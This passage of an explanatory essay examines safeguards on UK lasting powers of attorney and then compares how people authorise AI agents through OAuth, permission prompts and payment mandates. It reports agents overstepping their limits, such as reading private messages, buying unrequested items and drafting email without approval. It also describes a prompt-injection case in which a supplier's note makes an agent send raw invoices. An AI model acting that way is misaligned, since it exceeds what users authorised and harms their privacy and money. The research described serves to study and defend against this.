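At present an attorney or a person to notify who suspects fraud or pressure has to apply to the Court of Protection. Under the Act they can object to the OPG instead. Anyone else can also object, from the time the donor tells the OPG that she intends to apply until the OPG decides the application. The OPG must then not register the LPA unless the court directs it to, or the OPG is satisfied that no evidence reasonably supports the objection. The donor or an attorney has to ask the court for that direction.

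This would be a large change for someone in Eirlys's position. She could report what Doreen told her on the phone without starting a court case, and if the OPG found some support for it, Owen or Doreen would have to go to court. In *TA*, nobody had to tell KA's two sons about their mother's new LPAs, but under the same rule they could also have objected to the OPG if they had found out in time. The OPG already receives objections from relatives and councils, so the Act partly gives a legal basis to existing practice.

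The change also gives spiteful relatives more power. Suppose Doreen has left a nephew out of her will, and he produces an old text message in which she sounds confused. The OPG might decide that the message reasonably supports his objection, and Doreen would then have to go to court to appoint her own children. The ministry considered limiting who could object, but concluded that this wouldn't help because the relatives most likely to object maliciously are also the most likely to notice real abuse. The ministry is probably right, but the OPG will need enough staff to dismiss bad objections quickly.

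If the OPG registers an LPA electronically, the entry in the register will be sufficient proof of the LPA's contents anywhere in the UK, though not of its validity. Attorneys won't have to argue about whether a photocopy is acceptable. But if the entry is wrong, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake.

Chartered legal executives, who do much of the same work as solicitors, can now certify that a copy of a power of attorney matches the original. This change is separate from the digital service, and certifying a copy is unrelated to the certificate that Helen signed.

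### Where things stand in December 2026

The Act's only practical change so far, the one for chartered legal executives, took effect on 18 November 2023. The Lord Chancellor must make regulations to bring the rest into force. Soon after the Act passed, two practitioners, Heald and O'Connell, could not say when this would happen. Lawyers at Birketts later predicted, in an article called *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, that the rest would be in force in early 2026.

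That didn't happen. At the start of May 2026, the official text of the Act still listed all the changes to LPAs as not in force. In July the Office of the Public Guardian reported that it was working with the ministry on the service's design and the legislative changes needed "to begin live testing". It gave no launch date and said a service for millions of people needed time to get right. Ministers don't appear to have made the missing regulations or launched the service since then.

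Money may be part of the explanation. Today's Wills and Probate's *Digital reform of lasting powers of attorney* reports that the government's June 2025 Spending Review allocated nothing to digital LPAs, according to a freedom of information request by the website PowerofAttorneyOnline.co.uk. The OPG is funded by its fees, though, so it wasn't a candidate for that money. It had a small surplus in 2025 to 2026, when its income was 103.4% of its costs, but it also has to deal with record numbers of paper applications while it builds the digital replacement.

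A separate Powers of Attorney Bill, which the Labour MP Fabian Hamilton introduced on 12 November 2024, has made even less progress. According to the UK Parliament, it would have made attorneys tell the OPG when a donor died, placed duties on care homes and banks, and required a review of the OPG's powers to investigate attorneys. Hamilton was still arguing for regulated safeguarding procedures at banks in an October 2025 Commons debate (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

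Westminster Brief's *Powers of Attorney Bill* lists no activity on Hamilton's Bill after the day it was introduced. The Bill was a Ten Minute Rule Bill, which MPs mainly use to draw attention to an issue, and most such Bills get no further. These Bills lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so Hamilton's is very unlikely to become law.

### What happens to the private conversation?

The certificate depends on Helen talking to Doreen without Siân and Owen present. An online service could improve that conversation. The OPG could send Helen her own link, explain the role before she agreed to it, and ask her to type in what Doreen said about her attorneys and their powers. A provider who had asked only whether the donor was happy would struggle to answer honestly. If somebody challenged the LPA ten years later, the court would have a record made at the time, which it lacked in *RI*. The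 ministry also intends Helen to be able to report a worry directly to the OPG without Owen knowing.

The same service could make it easier to skip the conversation. Helen might receive an email at work and tick three boxes without speaking to Doreen. If she spoke to Doreen by video, she couldn't tell whether Owen was sitting behind the laptop. Set questions would help an inexperienced provider, but Owen could use them to rehearse answers with his mother, so Helen would need to ask a few of her own.

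Doreen might also need help with the website. If Owen sets up her account, he may choose the password, enter his own email address as hers and read the OPG's messages to her. An identity check would confirm that Doreen had held her passport up to the camera, but not that she controlled anything that happened afterwards. Owen can fill in a paper form too, but Doreen at least has the pages in front of her. The ministry recognised that paper gives people time to think, and said that it didn't want to lose this online.

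Electronic records won't settle the matter either. Suppose the OPG sees that Doreen and Helen signed within ten minutes of each other from the same internet address. Owen may have completed both steps himself at his mother's home, or Helen may have visited Doreen, talked to her for an hour and watched her sign, as a certificate provider should. To find out which happened, the OPG would have to contact Helen using details that Owen hadn't supplied.

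It would be safer to put the paperwork online and keep the conversation in person, as Singapore does. Doreen could fill in the form over several weeks, and the website could catch her mistakes. Helen would prove her identity beforehand, visit Doreen while the children were out, and record the answers on her own phone before Doreen signed. Siân and Owen could sign later from wherever they were. Donors who couldn't manage the website would follow the same steps on paper. If a visit was hard to arrange, ministers could allow a video call as an exception, and the certificate provider would have to write down the reason.

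## Does the system prevent abuse?

Suppose Helen does everything right in her conversation with Doreen Pugh, and the OPG registers the LPA. Eight years later Doreen has dementia, and Owen starts paying his own rent from her account. A better certificate would not have stopped him.

Three different things can go wrong with an LPA:

- Somebody forges it, or makes it without the donor's knowledge.
- The donor signs it herself, but doesn't understand it or is under pressure.
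- The donor makes a valid LPA, and an attorney later misuses it.

The certificate can catch at most the first two.

| Safeguard | Forged LPA | No understanding, or pressure | Later misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Only if a real provider meets the real donor | Yes, this is its main purpose | No |
| Letters and objections before registration | If the letter reaches the donor | If someone who gets a letter knows enough to object | No |
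| Identity checks (not yet in force) | Probably | No | No |
| Banks, conveyancers and care homes | If they get suspicious | If they get suspicious | If they get suspicious |
| OPG investigation | Yes, afterwards | Yes, but only once the donor lacks capacity | Yes, but only once the donor lacks capacity |

In a written answer to a question about both fraud and misuse (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), the Ministry of Justice listed three existing protections: the witness, the certificate provider and the four-week wait before registration. All three come before the attorney has done anything.

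A good certificate provider might reduce later misuse a little. Helen's questions led Doreen to require that both children agree to any loan from her savings. But if Doreen understands the LPA and freely chooses a dishonest attorney, Helen has no grounds to refuse to sign.

### Forged LPAs

The BBC's *Property fraud* reports that a stranger forged an LPA over the affairs of a woman it calls Marie, who had left her flat empty during the pandemic while she cared for her mother. The OPG registered the LPA. The stranger, who called herself Julie, then posed as Marie's sister and asked a firm in Manchester to sell the flat and pay the £280,000 into her own account. Marie found out only when the freeholder contacted her. When she got home, she found that somebody had drilled out the locks.

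The certificate did not prevent this. The form contained fake names and factual errors, and the signatures looked as though one person might have written them all. If Julie applied for registration as the attorney, the OPG should have written to Marie, but a letter to an empty flat or to an address the forger supplied would not have warned her.

The conveyancers wondered why someone with a flat in the south would use a firm in Manchester, and asked for a doctor's note confirming that Marie lacked capacity. None came, so they refused to act and the sale stopped. Marie was lucky that they asked. An attorney can often use a property LPA while the donor still has capacity, so a less suspicious firm might have accepted the registered document on its own.

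The BBC found that the OPG at the time had no fraud detection system for cross-checking the identities on applications and employed no trained fraud investigators. The OPG called such cases rare, but it couldn't know how rare forgeries were without looking for them. David Lammy, then an opposition MP, called the findings "a scandal of huge proportions" and wanted a "root-and-branch" review. In September 2025 he became Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the OPG, but identity checks are still not in force.

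Nobody stopped Anthony McErlean, the fake will writer, in time to protect his victim. Wansbroughs' *Rogue Attorneys* (2019) reports that he used his forged LPA to sell the man's house, buy expensive jewellery and cash in a substantial bond before the police arrested him. He went to prison for five years.

### Pressure and lack of understanding

The certificate should be most useful when the donor is present but confused or frightened. In *TA v Public Guardian*, the certificate failed because the provider asked almost nothing. Even a proper private conversation may not be enough if the donor doesn't see the provider as independent.

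The BBC's *Bank accounts locked and cash withdrawn after elderly gave power to law firm partner* investigated 30 cases involving Craybeck Law, a firm in Essex. Clients said a partner who was not a solicitor had persuaded them to appoint him as their attorney, and some said they had felt under pressure. One client, Carole, met him in a care home when she was in a lot of pain. She later had no bank cards or statements. He sold her house for £355,000, and it was soon back on the market for almost £100,000 more.

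Another woman, Petra, has anxiety and had told an NHS social worker that she was struggling with her bills. The social worker brought the partner on a professional visit, and Petra felt "very much" under pressure to appoint him. The next day she went to Citizens Advice, whose staff helped her suspend the process.

The firm denies wrongdoing. It told the BBC that a qualified person, usually a social worker, talks to each potential client, with no one from the firm present, to make sure they have capacity, and that it has processes to prevent coercion. The social worker denied putting pressure on clients. According to the Law Gazette, the firm reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and was considering legal action over what it called inaccuracies in the BBC's programme.

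These allegations are disputed, but they raise a problem with the certificate even if the firm did everything it describes. A social worker can be a certificate provider, and the 2007 Regulations don't exclude one whose colleague introduced the attorney. A client who depends on the social worker's team for support might not feel able to tell the social worker that she wants to refuse. Petra says she got help from people unconnected with either the attorney or the social worker.

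If the certificate fails, other safeguards are unlikely to catch the problem before registration. The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Power of Attorney* (2022) counted 47 objections made to the Court of Protection in 2019 and 277 made to the OPG in 2019 to 2020. The OPG received almost 920,000 LPAs in that financial year, so there were about 3.5 objections for every 10,000 LPAs. Very few LPAs may have deserved an objection, but the rate was at least partly low because very few people were in a position to make one. The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Power of Attorney* (2021) noted that people to notify don't always know enough about the donor's relationship with the attorney to comment usefully.

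According to the same document, the public and solicitors think the OPG carries out more checks than it does. This could make certificate providers less careful. Helen might assume that the OPG will notice anything she misses, while the OPG relies on her.

The system also has a gap after registration. The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) can't investigate if the donor has capacity, according to its *Investigations at OPG* (2026). If Owen bullied Doreen into signing while she had capacity, the OPG would direct her to the police or the council. She could revoke the LPA herself, but she would have to stand up to the person she had been too frightened to refuse.

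### Misuse of a valid LPA

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) describes a recent case in which a local authority suspected attorneys of neglecting the donor's care and giving away the donor's money. The attorneys would not provide accounts, so the OPG got evidence from financial institutions and found that the donor was in debt. The donor had also suffered significant injuries through neglect, and the police became involved. The Court of Protection cancelled both LPAs and appointed a professional deputy.

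The abuse could have happened even if the certificate had been flawless. To prevent it, someone would have had to monitor what the attorneys did, and nobody has that job unless a concern reaches the Office of the Public Guardian.

The OPG could make more use of its register, which includes attorneys' names. The BBC reported that the OPG doesn't appear to track attorneys who act for unusually many people. Denzil Lush, the former Senior Judge of the Court of Protection, pointed out that if several clients revoke the same attorney's powers, the OPG doesn't automatically ask why. It could presumably search the register for both patterns without asking donors to do anything.

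### What the OPG's figures show

The OPG's investigation service is struggling with demand:

| | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised | 11,266 | 13,183 |
| Accepted for investigation | 3,823 | 3,645 |
| Investigations closed | 2,959 | 2,982 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action | 11% | 13% |
| Average time to finish, in working days (target 70) | 138 | 198 |
| Investigations open at the end of March | 2,566 | 3,224 |

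An average of 198 working days is about nine months. An attorney can normally keep acting during that time unless the court intervenes, because the OPG can't remove one. It also can't recover money or prosecute anyone. It carries out 97% of its safeguarding risk assessments within two working days, so the most dangerous cases should not have to wait nine months for attention. The OPG has also hired more investigators, but they will take time to train.

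In 2025 to 2026, there were about 12 concerns and 3.4 accepted investigations for every 10,000 of the 10.6 million powers on the register. Thirteen per cent of closed investigations is roughly 390 cases, or one for every 27,000 powers. These rates are approximate because the OPG's totals also include concerns about deputies.

Another 5% of closed investigations ended in an alternative to court, such as asking the attorneys for revised accounts a few months later. The remaining 82% needed no further action, but these were not all false alarms. The OPG includes cases that its own investigation resolved and, according to its guide to investigations, cases where it lost the power to act, for example because the donor died. When an investigation takes nine months, an elderly donor is more likely to die before it finishes.

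Separate police figures in Report Fraud's *Trusted family members, friends, and carers stole £51 million from pensioners* show 764 reports of misused powers of attorney in 2025 to 2026, with losses of £34.6 million, or about £45,000 per report. These made up a fifth of all reports of fraud by abuse of position but more than a third of the losses, probably because an attorney can reach a donor's house and investments, while a carer with a stolen bank card usually can't.

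Professional Adviser's *Advisers urged to remain 'alert' as LPA financial misconduct complaints rise* (October 2026) reported that complaints about alleged financial misconduct under LPAs had reached a record of almost 12,000, according to a freedom of information request. If that covers a similar period to the OPG's 13,183 concerns, most concerns are about money. That would fit the earlier finding in Anthony Gold's *Complaints against Deputies and Lasting Powers of Attorneys* (about 2013) that almost all investigations concerned alleged financial abuse. Relatives and friends had made 38% of the referrals and local authorities 24%. But these are counts of allegations, and a rise could mean more abuse, more LPAs or more people who know where to complain.

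### Why nobody can read the abuse rate from them

The low rates per 10,000 powers probably leave out a lot of abuse, because the victim often has dementia and the person taking the money may also be the one who opens the bank statements. If Siân had died and Owen were the only attorney left, he could pay his rent from Doreen's account and it might go unnoticed. Her sister Eirlys might wonder why Doreen never had money for the hairdresser, but she couldn't see the account.

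Families discover some abuse only after the donor's death, when they find out how little is left, and by then the OPG can't investigate. When the OPG has concerns that could lead to an application to remove an attorney, it tells the attorney that they can step down, and it can't investigate them once they do. Stepping down protects the donor from further harm but doesn't recover any money already taken.

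The rates could also overstate abuse, because not every concern involves it. In one of the OPG's examples, a care home served an eviction notice on a donor because nobody had paid her fees. Her attorneys were honest but overwhelmed, and couldn't decide whether to sell her house. With help, they agreed on a way to defer the payment. The OPG now contacts attorneys about unpaid fees before opening a full investigation. Its totals combine theft with neglect, muddle and family quarrels, and don't show how many cases involve forgery or a bad certificate.

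The number of registered LPAs is also a poor denominator. The register includes LPAs that nobody has used yet, and probably some whose donors have died without anybody telling the OPG. Many people also have two LPAs. If attorneys were using only one registered LPA in ten for a donor who has lost capacity, and nearly all accepted investigations concerned those LPAs, the rate would be about 34 per 10,000, ten times the rate for the whole register.

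This makes trends hard to interpret as well. In 2016 to 2017 the OPG recorded 5,327 safeguarding referrals and had about 2.5 million powers on its register, or 21 referrals per 10,000 powers. The rate has since fallen to 12. Attorneys may have become more honest, but it's at least as likely that a larger share of registered LPAs now belong to healthy people.

### Lush's warning

In August 2017, a year after he retired, Lush said he would never sign an LPA himself. He had decided 6,000 power of attorney cases, according to the Law Gazette. He thought the lack of transparency bred suspicion and could have a "devastating effect" on families. Godfrey reports in *Former judge warns of 'lack of safeguards' in power of attorney* that Lush also called the promotion of LPAs a "crusade" that "demonised" deputies.

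Lush claimed that abuse occurs in about one in eight cases, which would be 1.3 million powers on today's register. But he first suggested the figure in 1998, nine years before anyone could make an LPA, so it must have described enduring powers, which had no certificate. He said nothing since had changed his mind, but acknowledged that "we have no real research" on the extent of abuse. Judges are unusually well placed to see how attorneys go wrong, but they see few of the families in which everything goes well.

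The Transparency Project published a reply by the barrister Victoria Butler-Cole, with contributions from two other lawyers. She compared Lush's estimate of one in eight with the 1,266 cases the OPG investigated in 2016 to 2017, about 0.05% of registered powers. Lush's rate would have meant some 300,000 cases, more than 200 times as many.

Her comparison shows that Lush's figure is far from anything on record, but it doesn't give the true rate of abuse, because investigations depend on somebody noticing and complaining. The rate could be anywhere from a few cases in 10,000 to more than 1,000 in 10,000, which is too wide a range to tell us much about whether the system prevents abuse.

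Other lawyers accepted that there were problems but disagreed with Lush's remedy. AOL's *Lawyer backs power of attorney orders despite ex-judge's concerns* (2017) quotes one solicitor who wanted to improve LPAs rather than throw "the baby out with the bathwater". Susan Sherry of Hill Dickinson said LPAs were a considerable improvement on enduring powers. That is probably true, but Lush was comparing LPAs with deputies.

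### Are deputies safer?

A deputy for property and money must send the OPG annual reports and take out a security bond, which is insurance that makes it easier to recover money the deputy misuses. Both safeguards apply whether or not a relative becomes suspicious.

The case of Gladys Meek shows what supervision and a bond can achieve. Two relatives who were her deputies spent her money on lavish gifts for themselves and their family. The OPG visited them and suggested that they ask the court to approve the payments retrospectively. Lush, who heard the case, removed them instead, and the bond was slightly more than enough to cover the sum he refused to approve. Butler-Cole rightly cited the case as evidence that deputies can be abusive too. But if the relatives had been attorneys, the OPG would have had no routine reason to visit, and there would have been no bond.

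Professional deputies and trust corporations can also cause problems. Legal Futures' *Irwin Mitchell's dilemma* (2026) reports that the law firm faces payouts to 261 Court of Protection clients because its trust corporation breached the self-dealing rule, which restricts people in a position of trust from doing business with themselves. Court supervision does not always work either. The BBC's coverage of Lush's warning described a man with dementia whose neighbour stole his property under an older kind of power of attorney. The court had ordered the neighbour to provide annual accounts but had left him in place, and it took five years for any safeguard to work.

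Deputies are much more expensive than LPAs, which cost £82 to register in 2022. That year the Ministry of Justice put the fees for a deputy at £371 for the application, £100 for an assessment and £320 a year for general supervision. The total over ten years is £3,671, excluding the bond, medical evidence and any legal fees. Smaller estates could qualify for minimal supervision at £35 a year.

The family also has to wait until the donor has lost capacity before applying, and then wait for the court, while the bills keep arriving. The court will usually appoint a relative who applies, but the choice is the court's, so Doreen might get Owen alone when she would have insisted on having Siân as well. An attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment on the donor's behalf if the donor gave that power, but a deputy can't, so a deputy isn't equivalent to an attorney for medical decisions.

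Supervising every attorney like a deputy would hugely increase the OPG's workload. There were 64,456 deputyships in March 2026, and the OPG was already taking an average of 22 working days to review each annual report, against a target of 15. If a million LPAs were in active use, it would have about sixteen times as many reports to read.

Lush was probably right that a deputy is safer for somebody with substantial savings and nobody she trusts. For Doreen, who has two children and a bungalow, the extra protection is harder to justify. She could get some of it within an LPA by instructing Siân and Owen to send yearly accounts to Eirlys or an accountant. Butler-Cole suggested this, and noted that, according to the OPG's guide, most people leave the instructions page blank. She also raised the idea of voluntary bonds for attorneys, although somebody would have to assess the risk to each donor's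 assets.

### Does the certificate itself prevent anything?

In the known cases, somebody other than the certificate provider raised the alarm: a care home manager in *Public Guardian v RI*, conveyancers in Marie's case and, as Rose reported, a county court judge in the Cornford cases. These cases would not include abuse that certificate providers prevented, because an LPA that a certificate provider stops never reaches the register or the courts. If Helen refuses to sign because Doreen is frightened of Owen, the OPG may never hear about it.

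The number of times providers refuse to sign a certificate would be useful evidence, but they don't have to report refusals, and the Office of the Public Guardian receives only signed certificates. Even a count could overstate how much abuse the system prevents, because a prospective attorney who is refused by one provider can look for another who will sign. The certificate requirement may also deter some people from seeking an LPA, although some of them might take the person's money in another way, such as by stealing a bank card.

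The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Lasting powers of attorney and deputyships* found broadly reassuring evidence of how the firms visited protected clients from theft and financial abuse, but called for better records of that work. Neither that review nor the ministry's user research on non-professional certificate providers tested whether donors understood what they had signed.

Comparing LPAs with the older enduring powers can't isolate the certificate's effect on abuse. The certificate was introduced with compulsory early registration, so any difference could be due to either change. The donors on the register also differ, because many of those with LPAs are still well.

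Interviewing donors again would be better. An independent assessor could visit 1,000 randomly chosen donors within a few days of the certificate and ask each one privately what the LPA does, whom they appointed and whether anyone pressured them into it. If 50 couldn't explain the LPA, the failure rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The visits would have to be prompt because a donor may later forget what she once understood, as KA perhaps did in *TA*. A frightened donor might also hide the pressure from the assessor, so the results would be more reliable about understanding than about coercion.

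That would measure how often certificates are wrong, but not whether they prevent abuse. To test prevention, the OPG could run a randomised trial, asking half of all certificate providers to return answers to a set of questions while the other half signed as they do now. Suppose 12 in 10,000 LPAs in the ordinary group led to a concern during the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 6 in 10,000, the trial would need roughly 39,000 LPAs in each group. The OPG receives that many applications in less than three weeks, but it might have to follow them for a decade, because most attorneys don't start managing a donor's money straight away. Even excellent certificates might not halve the number of concerns, since many would be about attorneys who misused a valid LPA.

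It isn't clear that anyone has carried out either study. The OPG is in the best position to start, because it keeps a copy of every certificate it registers and has thousands of investigation files. For each case it closes, it could record whether the problem was forgery, a donor who didn't understand or was under pressure, or later misuse, and whether the certificate provider had ever spoken to the donor alone.

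## How do people authorise AI agents now, and does anyone check that they understand?

Doreen Pugh could choose her children as attorneys, but she could not have chosen an AI system, because section 10 of the 2005 Act allows only an adult individual or, for property and money, a trust corporation. According to the government's explanatory notes, a trust corporation is the Public Trustee or a corporation that a court has appointed as a trustee or that official rules entitle to act as a custodian trustee.

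An AI system isn't any other kind of legal person either. In 2025 the Law Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* discussed whether that should change. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought it "not clear presently" that any AI system is advanced enough for legal personality, but expected the idea to get more attention. The paper made no proposals for reform, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025). Even if Parliament created a new kind of legal person for AI, that person would not be an individual aged 18 or over, so it could not be an attorney unless it qualified as a trust corporation or Parliament also amended section 10.

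Siân can't hand her job as attorney to an AI system, because an LPA cannot give an attorney the power to appoint a substitute. She could probably use an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions for someone) to sort her mother's bills and prepare the payments, but she would still be the attorney and would presumably have to answer for any mistakes.

Outside LPAs, Doreen can let an AI agent act for her whenever she likes. She needs no witness, certificate provider or registration.

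### How authority reaches an AI agent

Suppose Doreen is well and wants an AI agent to answer routine emails and do some of her shopping. She could give it authority in several ways and would probably use more than one.

| Method | Record | Limits | Who else checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | A digital token that lets the agent into her account | Which accounts and data it can reach | The email or calendar provider checks the token |
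| Permission settings | Her choice for each type of action | Always allow, ask first or block | Usually nobody |
| Approval prompt | Her answer about one action | That action | Usually nobody |
| Standing approval | A rule in the agent's settings | Any action that fits the rule | Sometimes another AI system |
| Signed payment instruction | Signed instructions and receipts | Such as which shops and items | The shop and payment firms check the signature and limits |

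Account access often relies on OAuth 2.0, a standard by which a person lets one online service use her account with another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, explain that the standard had to let access continue when the user was no longer present. This fits badly with the law of agency, under which an ordinary agent's authority ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity. If a user lost mental capacity through dementia, the AI agent could go on reading her email until the access token expired or somebody cancelled it.

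Permission settings don't always work as a user would expect. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". They found no way to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote web browser and could open Gmail freely. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the user's own computer, they found no way within the app to take back access to a folder. Doreen, who can revoke her LPA by signing a deed, might have had to uninstall the app to take back that access. These products change quickly, so some of this may be out of date.

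Many users grow tired of answering prompts and approve whole categories of action in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

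In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier provides a kind of second opinion, though the same company supplies both it and the agent. It assesses only the action and cannot detect whether the user understood what she had authorised.

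### Signed payment instructions

Payments have the most careful records. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Under AP2, an agent proves to a shop that it has permission to buy by presenting a "mandate", a digitally signed instruction. Doreen signs for the final basket after seeing it on her screen, or signs "open" mandates in advance if she wants the agent to buy without her. Open mandates can contain limits, such as allowed shops and acceptable items, according to the payments vendor Eco.

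AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase in which the agent fills a basket and pays after the user has left. Suppose Doreen asks her agent to buy a kettle from either of two shops. The agent signs for the basket with its own digital key and shows the shop Doreen's open mandate. The shop must check that the basket fits her limits, and the firm that provides her payment details must check the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The mandates and receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

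This is a better record than most certificate providers keep. If the agent bought a £900 coffee machine, Doreen could show that she had never authorised it. But if she signed an open mandate wrongly thinking that she would see the basket before paying, every check would still succeed, because the signature would be genuine and the kettle within her limits.

To prevent this, AP2 relies on a "Trusted Surface", a screen that must obtain the user's informed consent before she signs. Ordinary software must run the screen, not an AI model. However, the specification lets one company take on every role in the protocol, so the firm that supplies the shopping agent could also supply the consent screen. In England, an attorney may not certify the LPA that appoints them, and neither may their employees or family.

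AP2 is still developing. AP2's standardisation is continuing in working groups at FIDO, an industry association that sets standards for proving identity online.

### Do people refuse bad requests?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate isn't alarming on its own, because most prompts are for routine commands that should be approved. To find out how people respond to a prompt they should reject, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

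Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it supports the company's decision to replace prompts with its own classifier. The testers also worked in a practice environment where nothing of theirs was at risk, and might have been more careful with their own files. But the low stakes are unlikely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the testers had as little at stake at the start of a session as at the end.

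When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Some may want the work done another way, but they are evidently reading what they approve. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. So some people who stop reading prompts still supervise the agent by interrupting it.

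Programmers may not be much like Doreen, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

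One group approved or refused each action, and blocked about 60% of the seven extra actions. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven extra ones, of which participants blocked 54%. A third group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

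The third group blocked only about 40%, although Yan had thought their standing rules might protect people better. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer, and then they usually said yes. When the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of the 23 people who saw the request agreed.

Some of them may have understood perfectly well and wanted the lounge pass, particularly as the money wasn't real. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group only, so assignment to the groups was not entirely random. The study is therefore better evidence of how easily people extend an agent's authority than of how well they understand it. But all three groups reported feeling highly in control, including the one that let most of the extra actions through. Someone who asked them only whether they were happy, as the certificate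 provider did in *TA v Public Guardian*, would probably have got a similarly positive answer.

### Do they understand what they approve?

The problem is older than AI agents. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens that Android phones showed when people installed apps.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) directly measured people's understanding of agents' requests. They gave an example of why these requests can be hard to understand. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this last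 step has no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, who saw different amounts of information:

| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension score | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
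| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect of the steps spelled out | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

The improvement from the first row to the last is large. The difference between the last two rows is less certain, because the groups were small and the result is consistent with no effect. People who saw more also refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

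Better displays also take longer, at 33 seconds per prompt instead of 16, so someone who answered 100 prompts a day would spend an extra 28 minutes on them. The volunteers answered only 12 prompts after some practice, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they would have become less careful by the hundredth.

People's reports of their own understanding may be unreliable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said that they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another had approved a request, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

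Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to admit carelessness. The respondents were professionals using tools made for their own trade, and Doreen is unlikely to understand an agent better than they did.

Sometimes the prompt makes it impossible for users to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). One prompt asked the user to approve a command that ran a setup script. The command looked routine, but the prompt didn't show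 the script's code, which could do anything. These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people rarely report occasions when nothing went wrong.

If prompts work so badly, software could instead learn what each user tends to allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studies how people make permission decisions, with the aim of automating them. But an agent that learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment would learn to approve dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since the user may have been tired.

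### Proposals for recording delegation

Researchers have proposed better ways to record who gave an AI agent its authority. Most of these would help a bank or shop decide whether to deal with the agent, much as the OPG's access codes help a bank deal with Siân.

South and colleagues want a third party to be able to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. They would extend OAuth with three linked digital tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and gives details such as its known limitations. The user signs the third, a "delegation token", which can set out the agent's task, its limits, when its authority expires and how to revoke it.

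They intend the signature to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the agent its powers, but a valid signature shows only that somebody used Doreen's digital key. If Owen knows her phone password, it may not even show that she was there. At best it confirms that she signed, as the neighbour who witnessed her LPA did, without establishing that she understood what she was granting.

South and colleagues also suggest an easier way to set the limits. Doreen would write in ordinary English that the agent may pay household bills but must not touch her savings. An AI model would turn this into precise rules for other software to enforce, and Doreen would review and correct them. This is sensible because ordinary English is too vague to enforce reliably. But she would have to notice any mistake in the translation herself, and she might find the formal rules harder to follow than an LPA form.

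Other designs concentrate on keeping an agent within its authority:

- IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft standard that was due to expire in August 2026, would record an agent's identity, its task, its limits and the chain of people and agents through which its authority passed.
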